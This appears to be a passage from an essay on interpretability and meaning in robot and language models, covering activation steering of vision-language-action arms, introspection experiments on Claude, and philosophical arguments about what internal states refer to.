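*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenVLA and pi0. Many units in these networks add a fixed set of numbers to the network's activity, in proportion to how active the unit is. The researchers converted each set into scores for words and counted it as meaningful if at least four of the 30 top-scoring words followed a pattern. Meaningful sets were about as common after the network had learned to produce only robot movements as before.

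They then chose groups of units whose words were related to "fast" or "slow" and held those units at a fixed level of activity. In simulated tasks, the arm moved about 28 per cent further per step with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm, they used a network trained on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. The demonstrators had carried the penguin at different heights, but the demonstrations weren't labelled as high or low. Activating the "low" group made the arm take the lowest path. Activating the "high" group or randomly chosen units made little difference.

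In a similar test of speed, the "slow" group reduced the size of the movements the network commanded. However, the arm carried out only the unaltered network's commands during that comparison, so the test did not show whether the "slow" group would make the arm itself move more slowly.

This is modest evidence that a state named after a word can also be about something in the room. The demonstrations never paired the word "low" with a low path, so the network must already have connected the two in some way. However, Häon and colleagues chose the groups for the real arm by hand, and they warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". They also found that a set of numbers associated with "up" in one context may have a different effect in another.

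*RoboIRS* (2026) describes a study in which Swann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on robot models. They found some features for movements that transfer between situations and others for episodes the model had memorised, and confirmed a selection of them by steering. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a learned controller adjusts the units as the robot moves, and is trained to balance steering towards a concept against completing the task. For robots that navigate, *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) selects every unit whose top words, supplied by the model, include one from a list that somebody has to draw up for the concept.

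*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a better way to check whether features have been named correctly. The experimenters look for a small set of features that redirects an arm from a banana to an apple, then apply the same features after the two fruits have swapped places. The arm should still go to the apple if the features stand for the apple, but to the banana if they stand for the left side of the table, where the apple had been.

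### What a model's own statements are worth

Nobody could ask the lamp robot what it was looking for. A language model will answer such a question, but it was trained on many human answers to similar questions. Its answer may be right, but the fact that it matches what people say is poor evidence of that.

An experimenter can improve on this by adding something to the model's activity that the model couldn't have learned from the text it read. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and asked it to report what it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" to the activity while the model was reading the question, it reported detecting lightning, without having used the word earlier in its answer. Across many concepts, the model reported the added one about 54 per cent of the time at best. This rate fell to 9 per cent when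 the researchers switched off a few components that pass such information from one point in the text to another. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components had no such effect.

So a model's statement about itself can depend on the state it describes. But the same method also showed a problem with leading questions. When the researchers added nothing and began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" also scored highly in the lens while the model was reading the question, so even this answer, which would otherwise have looked invented, may have reflected something inside the model.

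Other statements are less reliable. Dehaene and colleagues note earlier work at Anthropic, which found that when a model adds two numbers, its account of how it did so has little to do with how it got the result. They compare this to the way people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. A chatbot that says it judged a lamp to be near a wall "by comparing the distances" may be giving the explanation a person would give. The lamp robot's engineer had a similar problem with observers.

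Models' reports of their feelings are even harder to use as evidence. When the researchers suppressed the most active directions in part of the network, Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became detached and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The suppressed activity therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general, not just about itself.

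### Where the content comes from

Even a complete account of how a chatbot works might not settle what its word "wall" refers to. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes 550 an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but none of them seems to explain this. The same network might have predicted people's favourite films if it had been trained on different data.

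Cappelen and Dever think the answer lies largely outside the network, a view called *externalism*. On one version, someone who uses the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers connects her to him, even if she knows almost nothing about him. Cappelen and Dever argue that existing versions are modelled too closely on human beings and need adapting to fit machines. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, so its history connects its numbers with credit risk.

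By the same reasoning, "wall" in a chatbot is about walls because the people who wrote its training text were writing about walls. Othello-GPT's lists of moves would be about Othello rather than cards on a shelf because they came from Othello games. But a printed dictionary's entry for "wall" is about walls for the same reason, and the dictionary has no concepts. To have a concept, a system must also use a state as a representation, and history may then settle what that state is about.

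In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He challenged them to do "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Finding a feature for "spider" isn't enough for this, since a model could be asserting that an animal is a spider, denying it or imagining it. A thought log would have to recover both the whole proposition and the model's attitude to it, and an unordered list of words provides neither. The proposal also sets a demanding standard for the observer's remark about the lamp robot, because having a concept of a light near a wall is different from believing there is one in the room.

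A defender of the intentional stance can reply that we don't need to wait for such a log. If a woman tells a chatbot that she is allergic to nuts, we can assume that it knows about her allergy and so predict how it will change a recipe and what it will tell her to ask in a restaurant. For Vehicle 3a, a plain description worked just as well as the mental one, but nobody has a plain description of the chatbot that predicts all this. By Dennett's rule, the chatbot's behavior shows a real pattern, and a more useful one than any in the earlier machines.

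The pattern no longer holds when the experimenters intervene. "It believes the passage is French" predicts the altered model's reports about the passage, and "it believes the passage is Spanish" predicts what it writes next, but neither predicts both. People can be inconsistent in this way too. A man may sincerely say that a glass floor is safe but refuse to step on it. We understand him because we know that fear can override what he says he believes. To understand the model, an observer has to know that its reports and its writing depend on different states.

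Sceptics hold that the meanings belong to the chatbot's users. Cohen and Beal's argument about the program that diagnosed meningitis seems to apply directly, since people write the chatbot's input and read its output. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, whose response appears in the same collection as Nanda's, think the new results are strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat learned associations. The "spider" experiment supports them, because no user typed or read the word, yet changing the state named after it changed the answer.

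That doesn't answer the sceptic's best argument. Imagine a model trained entirely on consistent stories about invented countries. Researchers could swap its internal state for one country with its state for another, and its answers about capitals and languages would change just as they did for France and China, although none of the countries exists. The swap shows that the model uses the state in its reasoning, but not that the state is about a real place. Showing that would require either the kind of history Cappelen and Dever describe or some working connection with the world. The robot arm's low path is a small example of such a connection.

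### A system that has learned the observers' words

Unlike the robots Clancey wrote about, a language model has learned the words its observers use. This makes some of their descriptions more likely to fit the model, because keeping track of what people mean by "France" or "Spanish" helps it predict what they write. Researchers therefore have much better reason to expect to find "France" in a language model than Li and colleagues had to expect "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT.

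But a lens that returns only words from a human vocabulary will make a model look as though it thinks in human concepts, because the lens can't show any others. If a model sorted rooms by a property people have no word for, the lens might return a few loosely related words, or nothing anyone recognised. This is a new form of the frame-of-reference problem. Because the system really does contain the observers' words, it is easier for them to overlook what else it contains.

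A tester can reduce the influence of a model's training text by making up a concept. Suppose she tells a model that controls a robot, "A plim is a lamp that stands nearer to a wall than to any door." No earlier text could have told it which lamps are plims. She can ask the model to define the word, pick out plims in photographs and drive to one. She can then move the doors and ask again. If the model succeeds at all of these, she can replace its internal representation of "wall" with its representation of "box". A robot that used one concept throughout should now call a lamp a plim if it stands nearer to a box than to any door, and should drive to such lamps when asked for a plim. If its answers changed but its route didn't, it would be using different internal states to talk and to steer.
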